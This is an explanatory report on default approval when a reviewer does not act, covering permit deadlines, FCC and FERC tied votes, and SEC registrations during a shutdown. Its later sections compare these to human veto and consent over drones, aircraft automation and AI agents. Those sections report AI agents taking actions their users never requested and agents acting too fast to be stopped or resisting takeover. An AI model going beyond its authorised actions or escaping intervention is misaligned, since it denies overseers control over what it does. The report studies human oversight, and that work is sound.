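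This record is remarkable, but its meaning depends on how the department counts the days. The department publishes the totals without saying whether the clock stops while an applicant answers questions, or whether an application returned as incomplete counts as decided. The Environmental Protection Agency also officially had almost no late reviews of new chemicals, because companies agreed to suspend the clock. The length of the deadlines matters too. If a routine authorisation takes two weeks, a two-month deadline won't speed it up, and the guarantee will never cost anything.

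Other figures do not depend on the clock. The department made 112,594 decisions in the same period, 3,990 more than the applications it received, so the number of pending applications must have fallen. It also says it cleared a backlog of more than 2,400 permits by August 2025. If the department returned many incomplete applications and applicants filed them again, the totals for decisions and applications would both be inflated, but the number pending would still have fallen.

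The refund may have had little to do with this. An executive order had committed the department to clearing the backlog, and it introduced new tools for tracking applications and finding bottlenecks. In July 2024 the state also created a programme called SPEED, in which approved outside contractors do the first review of certain permits, though the department still makes the decision. Without a similar agency that offered no refunds to compare it with, it is impossible to say how much each change contributed.

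The date from which processing time is counted can change how much time a reform appears to save. In a pilot scheme in ten counties, the department expects the average processing time for construction permits that deal with soil and stormwater to fall from 176 days to 103. Applicants have to attend several meetings before they apply, which may well prevent long exchanges about missing documents. But a developer who spends 50 days on meetings and redesign before filing would save only 23 days overall, even though the official average would fall by 73.

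A refund also gives the department little reason to issue a rushed denial. The fee is usually a small part of a project's cost, and a late application remains undecided, so nothing gets built without a review. For the same reasons, the guarantee does little to help an applicant whose application is stuck.

### What faster approval could do for housing in Los Angeles

If deadlines made approvals faster, they could increase the supply of housing. Gabriel and Kung (2024), in *Development Approval Timelines, Approval Uncertainty, and New Housing Supply*, estimate that cutting approval times by a quarter would have raised the rate at which Los Angeles completed apartments between 2010 and 2022 by 11.9 per cent. The increase would have been 33 per cent if faster approval had also persuaded developers to start more projects.

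The data cover the dates of 2,677 apartment projects with about 120,000 homes. The approval period starts with the developer's first application of any kind, including requests for zoning exceptions, and ends when the city issues the building permit. This avoids the problem of official clocks that start only with a complete application. Approval took 652 days on average. For projects finished by November 2022, the process from first application to occupancy took 1,413 days.

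The 11.9 per cent comes from a simulation with three steps:

1. Gabriel and Kung estimated how long approval and construction normally take for a project of a given size and type.
2. More than a third of the projects were unfinished in November 2022, so nobody knew how long their construction would take. For these, they drew a construction time at random from the range that their model predicted, leaving out any that would have put the completion date in the past.
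3. They shortened every approval time, left the construction times alone and counted how many more homes would have been ready by 28 November 2022.

| What changes | Extra homes finished by November 2022 | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| The expected approval time falls by 25 per cent | 7,375 | 10.3% |
| The unpredictable part of approval time shrinks by 25 per cent | 1,545 | 2.2% |
| Both | 8,478 | 11.9% |

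Gabriel and Kung call 11.9 per cent a lower bound, but their simulation uses the same projects and starting dates. All 8,478 homes would therefore have been finished eventually, and residents just get them sooner. The city gets more homes in the long run only if developers who finish early also start their next project early, which the paper's theory assumes they do.

The 33 per cent figure relies on a comparison of the city's 15 council districts over time. Gabriel and Kung looked at whether developers started more projects in a district when recent approvals there had been quick and predictable. This method is less reliable than the simulation because a council member who welcomes housing might speed up approvals and also attract developers in other ways. Some of the effect attributed to approval times would then be due to politics.

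The study also does not examine a deadline. It shows what the city would gain if approvals became faster and nothing else changed, but a shot clock might instead lead reviewers to rush denials. Those denials would not appear in the data, which include only projects that received a permit and exclude any whose permit expired or was closed.

Some of the delay is also outside the planners' control. Projects that needed a new underground power connection from the city's utility took 69 days longer to approve and 176 days longer to build. Gabriel and Kung estimate that these connections delayed the city's new homes almost as much in total as all the special planning approvals did. A 60-day deadline for planners would not shorten this delay. Projects that needed no special planning approval got their permits 197 days sooner than otherwise similar ones. Changing the zoning so that fewer projects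 need special approval might save more time than a deadline, and it would not tempt planners to deny applications they hadn't read.

### Deadlines or staff?

Faster decisions after a new deadline do not prove that the deadline was responsible, because legislatures often provide more staff at the same time. The FDA's drug centre, for example, grew from 1,041 employees in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005. After 1992, company fees introduced by the same law as the deadlines paid for part of this growth.

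The timing of approvals helps to separate the effect of the deadline from that of extra staff. Extra reviewers should speed up work throughout the year, but they would not create a peak in month 12 that moves to month 10 when Congress changes the deadline, so the deadline explains the bunching. However, Carpenter and colleagues found that approvals came faster when the centre had more staff, even after allowing for the deadlines. They associate each additional employee with about a 0.1 per cent higher chance of approval in any month, which would add up to a large effect across several hundred employees. A reformer who copies the FDA's deadlines without its budget should therefore expect approvals to bunch near the deadline, but perhaps not to come much faster overall.

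Having more reviewers than ever did not stop the FDA from approving drugs in a rush before the deadline either. This may be because each team uses all the time it has, or because staffing does not affect when companies submit late data.

The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, the new federal permitting law, sets deadlines for nearly every step of a federal environmental review. The Federation of American Scientists' *Build a Better BAAJA* (2026), written while the bill was before the House, describes unusual penalties for missing them. An agency that misses a deadline may have to reassign staff time, and if the delay goes on long enough, the head of a major permitting agency cannot travel more than 25 miles from headquarters.

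The act makes exceptions only for events such as natural disasters, national emergencies and long government shutdowns, not for a shortage of staff or money. The agency has to prove such an event by clear and convincing evidence.

The Federation, a think tank that works on science policy, doubts that this will get projects built much faster. It argues that Congress has to authorise and then provide enough money to restore the agencies' capacity. It also points out that federal environmental review applies to only a fraction of projects, since a project on private land with private money and only state and local approvals doesn't need it. A deadline doesn't add staff. If an agency has one hydrologist for 30 reviews, the penalty of reassigning staff only moves her from one review to another, and the reviews she leaves will be late or done by somebody less qualified.

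Supporters of strict deadlines argue that almost every slow agency can claim to be short of staff, so a law that accepted this excuse would rarely bind anyone. Judges decided motions faster under the six-month list, even though it gave them no extra help. The Environmental Protection Agency's chemical reviews were no faster in 2025 despite new funding and hires, so more money does not guarantee speed. Supporters also argue that an agency head who can't leave Washington has a personal reason to find out why a file has been delayed for a year.

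The reply works best against neglect, because a deadline can make officials decide when they already have enough staff to do so. But the judges' example suggests that the gain may be small, since the list saved about 4 per cent of the time. Halving review times will probably require more reviewers or less to review. Refusing to excuse staff shortages also makes a cursory review more attractive, because the travel ban penalizes lateness but not carelessness.

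Pennsylvania could provide better evidence. Its refund deadlines still apply to permits in the SPEED programme, so outside contractors add capacity without changing the deadlines. If those permits are decided much faster than similar ones that only state employees review, the extra staff are probably the reason. However, applicants choose whether to use a contractor, and the ones who do may have simpler projects or better consultants. The state could correct for this by assigning contractors at random when more applicants want one than it can supply.

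## Approvals that took effect because nobody decided

Under deemed approval, an application is approved when the deadline passes, even if the agency's commissioners have read the whole file and split two to two, or the agency has closed because Congress has not funded it. Extra reviewers cannot help in either case.

### A tied vote on Verizon's broadband

In December 2004, Verizon asked the FCC to stop applying several rules to its broadband services, including those for common carriers, which must serve all customers on regulated terms. By statute, such a request, called a forbearance petition, "shall be deemed granted" if the FCC does not deny it within a year, or somewhat longer if the FCC extends the deadline. Just before the year was up, the FCC extended the deadline to 19 March 2006, according to its notice reprinted in Light Reading's *Verizon Gets FCC Relief*.

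With one of the FCC's five seats empty, the commissioners split two to two on a draft order that would have granted part of Verizon's petition and denied the rest. The deadline passed without an order, so Verizon got everything it had asked for.

The two commissioners who voted for the draft had not supported a full grant, and the other two probably wanted less relief than it offered. Commissioner Michael Copps complained that the outcome "erases decades of communications policy in a single stroke", according to InternetNews' *Verizon's Broadband Regulatory Relief*. If he voted against the draft, as seems likely, voting for it would have preserved more of that policy. Under this default, the whole petition is granted if opponents reject a compromise and cannot find a majority to deny it.

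The FCC's chairman, Kevin Martin, nevertheless spoke of "granting Verizon's petition". RCR Wireless' *FCC inaction frees Verizon's wired broadband service from common-carrier rules* reported that it was unclear which regulations no longer applied. Within days, AT&T was planning to ask for similar relief, according to *Bells Continue Deregulatory Onslaught* (Carlson, 2006). The FCC had written no order from which AT&T and its opponents could learn what a company had to prove.

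### Why the court found nothing to review

Sprint Nextel and other competitors sued. In *Sprint Nextel Corporation v. Federal Communications Commission* (2007), the D.C. Circuit held that it had nothing to review, because courts review agency actions and the FCC had taken none. The competitors argued that the tied vote amounted to a denial, since a tie normally leaves things as they were. But the court treated the votes as acts of individual commissioners. Because the commission itself had neither granted nor denied the petition, the statute determined the outcome, and the court concluded that "Congress, not the Commission" had granted it.

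The lack of stated reasons was another obstacle. A court judges an agency's action by the agency's own reasoning, and sends back even a correct result if that reasoning is wrong. The FCC had to explain itself only if it granted or denied a petition. The two commissioners who backed the draft had issued a joint statement, but it could not justify a full grant, which they had not wanted.

The competitors warned that the FCC could now avoid court review of any petition it liked by not acting. Comptel, a telecom trade group, had made a similar complaint in 2006, accusing the chairman of abdicating his responsibility to the public (*Briefs*, 2006). The court answered the competitors that Congress had chosen this system and that nothing suggested bad faith. It conceded that petitions that divided the commissioners evenly, perhaps the hardest ones, would escape review. The FCC (2009) later adopted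 procedural rules for forbearance petitions, but only Congress can change the default.

### How Congress made ties at FERC reviewable

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates wholesale electricity. A utility that wants to change its rates or terms of service must give FERC 60 days' notice, and the change then takes effect unless FERC acts. FERC has five seats and decides by majority vote, so when one seat is vacant, a 2–2 tie can let a change take effect.

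The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) deadlocked over a 2014 auction in New England, in which power plants bid for payments for promising to be available. Prices rose steeply. According to Public Citizen, the consumer group that challenged the result, two commissioners wanted a hearing on whether the rates were lawful. The other two thought that FERC could not question rates from an auction held under rules it had approved. The rates took effect without a decision. The Troutman Energy Report's *D.C. Circuit Holds That FERC Deadlock Is Unreviewable Under FPA, APA* (2016) explains that the court held in 2016 that it could not review them. The judges left it to Congress to remedy any unfairness.

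Under a law Congress passed in 2018, if FERC lets the 60 days expire because its commissioners are tied or too few to vote, its failure to act counts as an order accepting the proposed change. Each commissioner must explain his or her views in writing, on the record. An opponent first asks FERC to reconsider, and can go to court if the commissioners are still deadlocked 30 days later.

One of the first court rulings under this law concerned PJM, which runs the grid for about 50 million people in the mid-Atlantic and Midwest and holds similar auctions. In December 2019, FERC voted two to one to make PJM raise low bids from power plants that received state subsidies. PJM filed a much narrower rule in July 2021. The commissioners split two to two on it, so it took effect that September, replacing the rule the majority had ordered.

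In *PJM Power Providers Group v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2023), the Third Circuit upheld a rule that took effect after FERC's commissioners deadlocked. Power producers had argued that a deadlocked commission has no reasons, so a court must always strike down what it lets through. The court instead treated the supporters' 86-page joint statement as the explanation for FERC's constructive approval, considered the opponents' statements too, and applied the same lenient standard that it applies to majority decisions. It saw no special danger in letting two commissioners prevail, because two are also a majority when only three vote. The court left open whether a rate may take effect when FERC has too few members to vote.

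This remedy would have helped Verizon's competitors less. They could have challenged an order, but apparently no commissioner had argued for the full grant, so the court would have had no reasons to examine. The 2018 law works when at least some commissioners support the filing as it stands.

### The Southeast's electricity exchange

In February 2021, a group of utilities including the Southern Company, Duke Energy and the Tennessee Valley Authority proposed the Southeast Energy Exchange Market. Its automated platform would match buyers and sellers of electricity every 15 minutes and use transmission capacity nobody else had reserved. To take part, a company had to own or control power generation in the region or have customers there. Clean-energy companies and environmental groups objected that this would shut out competitors.

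FERC twice found the proposal deficient, and each time the utilities' answer restarted the 60-day period. The last period began on 11 August. On 13 October, FERC announced in its *Notice of Filing Taking Effect by Operation of Law* (2021) that the agreement had taken effect the day before because the commissioners were "divided two against two". Jeff Dennis of Advanced Energy Economy, a trade group, pointed out that the utilities could now go ahead without any conditions from FERC (S&P Global (2021)). A city also loses the chance to set conditions when it misses a deadline and a building permit is approved by default.

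The commissioners disagreed about which filings had taken effect. The notice listed eight, but in a statement published by FERC, Commissioner James Danly, who had voted for the exchange, called the notice deficient and said all twelve related filings had taken effect. FERC dealt separately with the utilities' changes to their transmission terms and approved them by majority vote in November.

Opponents of the exchange asked FERC to reconsider on 12 November. FERC rejected their requests as two days late. The dispute turned on a long weekend and two public holidays:

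| How to count | Last day for FERC to act | Last day to ask FERC to reconsider |
|---|---|---|
| The bare words of the statute | Sunday 10 October | 9 November |
| FERC's method | Monday 11 October, Columbus Day | 10 November |
| The D.C. Circuit's method, which skips final weekends and holidays | Tuesday 12 October | 12 November, the day after Veterans Day |

Because nobody had issued the order, it had no date. The opponents had to infer one, and they needed a court to confirm that they had got it right. In *Advanced Energy United, Inc. v. FERC*, the D.C. Circuit ruled in July 2023 that their requests were on time and sent them back to FERC for an answer. The court did not decide whether the exchange itself was lawful, although it found fault with FERC's separate approval of the transmission terms.

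The exchange, which had been running since November 2022, kept running. Almost six months after the ruling, opponents sued again because FERC had still done nothing, according to Earthjustice's *Unlawful Southeastern Energy Market Remains in Operation Due to FERC Inaction*. The Southeast Energy Exchange Market's *FERC Unanimously Affirms SEEM, Strengthening the Southeast Energy Market* (2025) reported that FERC upheld the exchange in March 2025. FERC took almost three and a half years after the tie to explain why the proposal was acceptable.

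The exchange has apparently not gone badly. Utility Dive reports that it traded an average of about 80,000 megawatt-hours a month in the year to October 2024, and that its auditor thought it had "performed well under its limited scope". FERC's 2025 decision was unanimous, which suggests that the tie did not let through a proposal that most commissioners would have found unlawful. But by then the market had operated for more than two years, and rejecting it would have been far more disruptive than in 2021. FERC also ordered a change to let some entities from outside the region take part, a condition it might have imposed at the start.

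### Share offerings while the SEC was closed

A company that wants to sell shares to the public must first register them with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Under the Securities Act of 1933, the registration takes effect 20 days after filing unless the company includes a "delaying amendment", which postpones this until the SEC declares the registration effective. Companies usually include one because they prefer to have SEC staff review what they tell investors, according to *Shutdown silver lining* (Loizos, 2025).

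The government shutdown that began on 1 October 2025 sent about 90 per cent of the SEC's staff home. A company could remove its delaying amendment and wait 20 days for its registration to take effect, but this did not suit an ordinary initial public offering, a company's first sale of shares to the public. Such companies usually leave the price out of the registration until just before the sale. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2025) explains that they could normally do so only if the SEC itself declared the registration effective. Another firm, McGuireWoods (2025), had therefore advised that traditional offerings could not use the 20-day route.

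On 9 October, SEC staff relaxed the restriction. A company could leave out the price, let the 20 days run and set the price within the next 15 business days, as Davis Polk explains. SEC staff did therefore make a decision, but it covered a whole class of offerings and did not involve reading any particular company's accounts.

The best available count covers filings from 1 October to 6 November. LexBlog (2025) describes the 23 filings that relied on automatic effectiveness during the 2018–19 shutdown as roughly a sixth of the new total, which puts that total at around 140. About 73 per cent were amendments to earlier filings, so SEC staff may already have commented on many of them. Nineteen were unusual deals, including equity lines, which let a company sell shares to an investor over time. There seems to be no comparable count for investment funds.

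By early November, some of the registrations had taken effect and several newly listed companies had begun trading, including shell companies that raise money to buy another business. None of the 23 filings from the earlier shutdown is known to have taken effect automatically.

After the government reopened, the SEC confirmed that companies remained liable for false or misleading statements and that the laws against fraud still applied, according to DLA Piper's *SEC publishes filing guidance following end of government shutdown* (2025). The SEC also let pending registrations take effect after their 20 days. Companies did not have to put the delaying amendment back (Mondaq's *Back in Business*).

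Nobody seems to have published a comparison of later lawsuits, corrected accounts or investor losses, so it is unknown whether the unreviewed offerings caused problems. A simple comparison with other offerings could mislead. Companies with doubtful accounts had a reason to go ahead while the reviewers were away, but banks and lawyers worried about liability may have let only their safest clients do so. A better study would take companies whose reviews had reached the same stage on 1 October and compare those that went ahead with those that waited. It would also need the comments SEC staff had already made, since an offering with only one small question outstanding had mostly been reviewed.

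### Who gains from a tie

When inaction counts as approval, a commissioner who supports an applicant only has to stop her opponents from winning the vote. The table shows how many supporters this takes on a commission like FERC, which needs three members present to vote.

| Commissioners voting | Votes needed to reject | Supporters needed to prevent a rejection |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 |
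| 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | They cannot vote | 0 |

With four commissioners, a filing can take effect with two supporters, although ordinary approval would need three votes. The Southern Alliance for Clean Energy's *FERC Deadlocked, SEEM Moves Forward* (2021) made the same point about the exchange, which only a majority against it could have stopped. A utility can therefore gain by filing while a seat is vacant, and politicians who favour the filing can gain by leaving the seat empty. A commissioner who withdraws over a conflict of interest also changes the count. Nothing in these cases shows that anybody arranged a tie.

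Deemed refusal would give opponents the same advantage, since two of them could block a filing by refusing to join a majority. But the public can more easily hold a commissioner responsible for a recorded vote than for a missed deadline. Martin presented Verizon's relief as an FCC grant, but the court later held that the FCC had not granted it.

### Why an applicant should not have to wait for a stalled agency

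The applicant usually has no control over a vacancy or a shutdown. Without the 20-day rule, a company that needed to raise money in October 2025 would have had to wait for Congress to settle a budget dispute. Without a similar rule at FERC, two commissioners could block any new rate for as long as a seat stayed empty. The neighbours of a building project can complain that nobody notified or heard them, but the opponents of the electricity exchange had filed detailed objections for months before the deadline.

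The case for approval is particularly strong for electricity rates, because American law starts from the utility's right to set them. The Third Circuit stressed that FERC's role is to check whether a new rate is lawful, and that the utility does not have to show the old one was unjust. If every tie led a court to cancel the new rate, an opponent could defeat this right by suing. FERC can also replace an unjust rate later, on its own initiative or after a complaint. However, the opponent then has to prove that the rate is unjust, and a commission that is still tied cannot rule in the opponent's favour.

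Liability also makes automatic approval safer when people can sue over the harm it might cause. An investor who loses money because a company lied in its registration can seek compensation even if no official read the document. Verizon's large business customers were in a weaker position. Their lawyer warned that the default grant would make price increases more likely, according to Computerwoche's *FCC exempts Verizon from broadband regulations*. A customer who pays more because a price rule has lapsed may have no legal claim, since the higher price may be lawful.

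Closures and ties may also need different solutions. A legislature could stop the clock during a shutdown, as the new federal permitting law does for long ones, though applicants would then have to wait longer. For a tie, it could make the approval temporary and require a fresh vote once the empty seat is filled, much as the FCC's interim cable franchises let a company start work before the local authority decides. Temporary approval would suit electricity rates, which FERC can change for the future, but not share offerings, because investors would already have bought the shares by the time the SEC reviewed the company.

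## Experiments with people who have limited time to stop a machine

Under the SEC's 20-day rule, a share offering goes ahead unless an official intervenes. Engineers build drones and other supervised machines to work the same way, except that the supervisor may have only 30 seconds to object. Researchers can have people supervise such a machine, arrange for it to do something wrong and count how often they stop it, which would be much harder to do in a planning office.

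### Approval and veto on a ten-level scale

In 1978, Sheridan and Verplank of MIT ranked the ways in which a person and a computer can share a task. At level 1 the computer offers no help, and at level 10 it acts without regard to the person. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, developed the idea into a framework for deciding which functions to automate and how far. It treats gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out as separate stages. The middle of the original scale matters most here:

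| Level | What the computer does | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Suggests one action | Nothing happens |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Nothing happens |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The action goes ahead |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the person | The action has already happened |

Researchers call level 5 management by consent and level 6 management by exception. Level 5 works like an ordinary permit system, in which an applicant cannot build until somebody approves, and level 6 works like deemed approval.

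Suppose a machine proposes 100 actions, of which 95 are sound. At level 5, a careful supervisor approves the 95 sound actions and ignores the other five. At level 6, she vetoes the five bad actions and ignores the rest. She presses far fewer buttons at level 6 but does almost as much checking, because she still has to look at all 100 actions to find the five bad ones. If she leaves at level 5, the work stops and somebody soon complains. If she leaves at level 6, the work continues and the five bad actions go through. They also go through at level 5 if she approves all 100 without looking.

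### Thirty seconds to stop a drone from firing

Cummings and Mitchell tested a veto of this kind in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*. Twelve students and military personnel each supervised four simulated drones attacking a list of targets. After about two hours of training, each person did two half-hour sessions, one with seven unexpected events and a busier one with 13.

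The researchers randomly assigned three people to each of four versions of the software. In three versions, the operator armed and fired the weapons herself, with different amounts of help in planning. In the fourth, the software armed and fired them automatically, but a box appeared up to 30 seconds before each action to let the operator veto it.

The main test of vigilance came when commanders announced in a chat window that they had removed a target from the list. The operator then had to make sure that no drone attacked it. This happened about three times in the busier session and twice in the quieter one. The 12 operators wrongly destroyed eight targets, seven of them in the busier session. If every operator had the planned number of removals, they destroyed about 19 per cent of the removed targets in the busier session and 4 per cent in the quieter one.

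The effect of the default was less clear than the effect of the workload. Operators with the veto made more of these errors than two of the other groups, but so did operators who did everything by hand, and the differences between versions were not statistically significant. Each group had three people, so one inattentive person could have produced the differences. *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005), a longer account of the same experiment, reports that the veto version performed best on several measures but had more mistaken strikes on friendly targets.

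Operators with the veto had less to do and more time to watch the screens. They seemed to understand the current situation best, although they were no better at predicting what would happen next. Cummings and Mitchell suspect these operators became complacent and let the computer fire without checking the updated list. This is plausible, but it cannot explain the errors of the people who fired by hand. The researchers advise against relying on a veto where a mistaken action would do serious harm, such as releasing a weapon, and think it more suitable for reconnaissance. That advice would make sense even if people caught as many errors with a veto as with an approval button, because the few they missed would do more harm than in reconnaissance.

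The operators could also ask for a later attack time, much as a planner asks an applicant for an extension. Requests made at least 15 minutes ahead almost always succeeded, while those made at the last moment always failed. Overloaded operators asked for more delays, but deciding when to ask took attention away from the drones. In the busier session, operators scored worst when their software highlighted upcoming busy periods and suggested postponing attacks. They tried to perfect the whole schedule and neglected what was happening at the time.

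One overloaded operator concentrated on two drones at a time and missed three targets. Another tried to watch all four, missed six targets and left one drone circling for nearly five minutes before noticing that it had stopped following its plan. An office with too many files faces a similar choice. It can either concentrate on some and set the rest aside, or try to keep up with all of them.

None of the four versions was a true level 5, so the experiment cannot show whether a veto is worse than required approval. Ruff and colleagues compared the two more directly in two studies, with one person supervising up to four simulated aircraft. According to Cummings and Mitchell, performance in the 2002 study was better with required approval than with a veto or manual control, but the 2004 study found no difference. The evidence that people supervise better when the machine needs their approval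 is therefore weak.

### People approve things they have not understood

Requiring approval can also fail. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, asked 30 Boeing 757 pilots to fly eight simulated descents while responding to instructions from air traffic control. Every descent contained a conflict. Either the instruction had incompatible goals, or the aircraft's automatic systems were about to carry it out incorrectly.

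The pilots had to consent before the automation acted, but they often failed to notice the conflict and let the automation proceed. They did worse under time pressure, and worst when the problem lay in how the automation would carry out the instruction. They were trained professionals doing a familiar task, and every flight contained a conflict, so an approval is poor evidence that the reviewer understood what she approved. A signed building permit may have had no more scrutiny than one that took effect by default.

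In a survey of 206 airline pilots, most nevertheless preferred management by consent, in which the machine acts only with their approval, mainly because it kept them in control. They leaned towards management by exception, in which the machine acts unless they veto it, when time was short, the workload was heavy or the task was not critical. This preference is sensible for tasks that are not critical. But people also miss errors under time pressure and heavy workloads, so pilots may want to rely on a veto when they are least able to use it.

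A supervisor with a veto also has to decide when to step in. Dekker and Woods studied this decision with air traffic controllers, pilots and dispatchers in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*. They used a proposed system in which aircraft would choose more of their own routes and controllers would handle only the exceptions. A controller who intervenes early may disrupt a flight that would have been fine, but one who waits until the danger is obvious may have too little time to resolve it. A planner deciding whether to wait for more information faces much the same dilemma.

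Automation can also make a supervisor lose track of what is going on, and a machine may then sit idle because she hasn't noticed that it needs attention. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, estimated how many drones one person could handle. Lost awareness reduced the predicted number by 36 per cent, even under management by exception. A manager who expects a veto system to let one employee supervise many more machines should therefore allow for the time she needs to work out what is happening after each interruption.

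Ruff and Calhoun (2013), in *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles*, describe an Air Force experiment in which people took longer to plan routes with highly automated software because they checked suggestions that they knew might be wrong. In later experiments, each person assigned tasks to several drones and then changed the drones' routes. People performed better when both jobs had a similar level of automation. When one job was highly automated and the other was not, they sometimes acted on a false belief about what the software would do by itself.

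The same confusion could arise in an office that applies several defaults, as councils in New South Wales do. An official who mixes up the defaults could lose the power to refuse without realising it.

### Supervising AI software

No published experiment seems to have given people a fixed time to veto the actions of a modern AI agent (software that carries out tasks such as sending emails or making purchases). The closest studies examine whether people notice when an agent is doing something wrong. These are preprints and a student project, so their findings call for more caution than peer-reviewed ones.

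Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people without a software background to supervise a simulated agent for a day's worth of tasks. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved or rejected every action, and a second relied on an automatic reviewer. The third set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

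The group with rules did worst, blocking a share of unrequested actions 20 percentage points lower than the group that judged every action separately. People had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them during the day. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, people had approved 133. Yan's figures imply that even the group that judged every action let through roughly 40 per cent of the unrequested ones.

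*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people who oversaw coding work by AI agents. They missed errors despite running tests and inspecting the results, because they never produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They had no countdown, so deemed approval was not to blame. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success at finding defects varied a lot. A longer review period would not have helped them much if they had spent it repeating the wrong tests.

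*The Impact of AI Execution Autonomy on User Task Performance* (Qasemzadeh, 2026), a master's project, reports a more favourable result from 160 people who started an exam registration task. Some filled in the form themselves, some edited a suggestion, and some could only accept, reject or regenerate the system's choices. People with either kind of help finished faster, made fewer errors, gave up less often and intervened fewer times than those who filled in the form by hand. The study counted breaches of the registration rules as errors, so it shows that automation can save work on a simple form, but not that people will stop a system that has chosen badly.

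A person who notices a problem may still be unable to stop it. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classifies 695 failures of AI agents. In 60 of them, the failure was visible but nobody had a meaningful chance to intervene, because the agent acted too fast or never paused for approval. In another 42, somebody tried to stop the agent or take over but did not regain control. These are collected incidents, so they do not show how often agents fail in normal use. But they suggest that a veto over software depends on the mechanism that carries it out, whereas a council's denial of a permit takes legal effect as soon as it is valid.

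### The Patriot missile in 2003

American air defence crews had to make such decisions in combat. During the invasion of Iraq, the Patriot missile system misclassified a British Tornado as a missile that homes in on radar, and an American F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. Patriot missiles destroyed both aircraft and killed three airmen. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a report for the Army Research Laboratory, Hawley (2007) counts 11 Patriot engagements by American units in that war. The other nine were successful attacks on enemy missiles.

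The public record does not establish that these deaths were a failure of management by exception, in which the crews had a veto and did not use it in time. Hawley explains in an essay for CNAS (2017), a defence think tank, that Patriot has a semi-automatic and an automatic mode. In its unclassified summary, the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, describes the operating protocol as "largely automatic", but does not state which mode either battery was using or how long the crews had to intervene.

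More is known about the Tornado. The crew that shot it down "fired in perceived self-defense" and followed existing procedures, according to the US Central Command finding in DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). This suggests people decided to fire because of a false alarm, which is closer to a hurried approval than to a missed veto. The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004), a report on the Royal Air Force's inquiry, says the crew that fired had 60 seconds to decide. Crews also had roughly 90 seconds to detect and engage some short-range Iraqi missiles, according to the Arms Control Association.

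Before those 60 seconds began, the Tornado's system for identifying itself as friendly had failed. The Register's *'System error' downed RAF Tornado* (2004) reports that a British minister also blamed the "wide classification criteria" Patriot used to recognise missiles. Earlier tests had shown that Patriot could misclassify aircraft, but Hawley found that the crews' training did not reflect this. The Army's inquiry criticised the training for its "rote drills", and the culture around Patriot encouraged crews to react quickly and trust the system without question. Hawley therefore warns against blaming the operators too heavily, since they largely did what the Army had taught them.

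The system's record with friendly aircraft could also lead crews to trust its alarms too much. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and Patriot crews shot down two of the aircraft, or about one per 20,000 sorties. A crew could reasonably conclude that the system almost never made a fatal mistake about a friendly aircraft. But crews needed to know how often an alarm that led to a launch was false, and that was two times in 11, or 18 per cent. Friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one, so even a tiny error rate could produce a large share of false alarms.

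The Defense Science Board recommended more operator control over the system's major actions. Hawley agreed that soldiers should make the final decision to fire, but argued that they do not really control a system if they accept its recommendations uncritically. He also called for more expert crews. Moving Patriot from level 6 to level 5 would not by itself have given the crew real control, because they would have seen the same false alarm and had the same minute to question it.

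### From seconds to weeks

Some researchers doubt that the ten levels predict behaviour well, even in the settings engineers designed them for. David Kaber, an engineer at North Carolina State University, opened a journal issue on the subject with a critique of such models, according to EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*. Jamieson and Skraaning agree with much of it. They accept that models based on how people process information may not describe what operators do in complex systems, and they want research to move from artificial tasks to real workplace problems.

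The drone experiments support this criticism. Ruff and colleagues at first found that consent worked best, while Cummings and Mitchell found that the version they considered closest to it worked worst. Cummings and Mitchell attribute much of the poor result to the way the screen highlighted busy periods and to the button for requesting delays, neither of which is related to the level of automation.

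The scale's main use is to help designers decide what to automate, which is how Parasuraman and colleagues present their framework. They stress that automation changes what people do rather than simply replacing them. Levels 5 and 6 specify exactly who has to act and what happens if nobody does, although they cannot predict how well a tired operator will act. A statute on deemed approval is limited in the same way, because it fixes what happens when a reviewer doesn't respond but not how carefully anyone reads the file.

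A planner's longer review period doesn't rule out a comparison with the drone operator, because both have to divide their attention between cases. A planner with 200 files and 60 days, or about 43 working days, has a little under two hours per file if she does nothing else. The deadline is a poor guide to how much attention each file will get. The finding that heavier workloads lead to more missed errors should therefore apply to her as well, although the size of the effect could be very different.

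Other differences matter more. The planner can ask a colleague, visit the site or return to a difficult plan the next day. She may also never open the file, whereas the veto box appeared on the operator's screen. The experiments also left out most of the incentives behind rushed denials. The drone operators could win 50 dollars for the best performance, but they did not have to defend a veto in court, face angry neighbours or worry about a developer's next application. Nor were the drones' proposals designed to take advantage of an overworked reviewer. The experiments can therefore suggest how often a busy person will miss an error, but not whether she will refuse a sound application to protect herself.

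An experiment much closer to permit review could give experienced planners a week to deal with a stack of realistic applications, some with planted defects, alongside their other work. For half of the planners, chosen at random, an application left undecided at the deadline would count as approved. For the rest, it would count as refused. Some planners in each group would have to give written reasons for any denial. Researchers could count the defects each group missed, the sound projects it turned down, and how many of those refusals came on the last day.

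## Holds on AI agents' actions that end in execution

People who use AI agents often want them to ask before doing something risky. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 agent systems in production use and found that 15 ask people to approve actions while the agent is running. The user may be away when the request arrives, so the agent's designer has to choose what the agent does if no one answers. A legislature makes the same choice for a planning office, but an agent's reviewer may have 30 seconds instead of 60 days.

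### How software puts an action on hold

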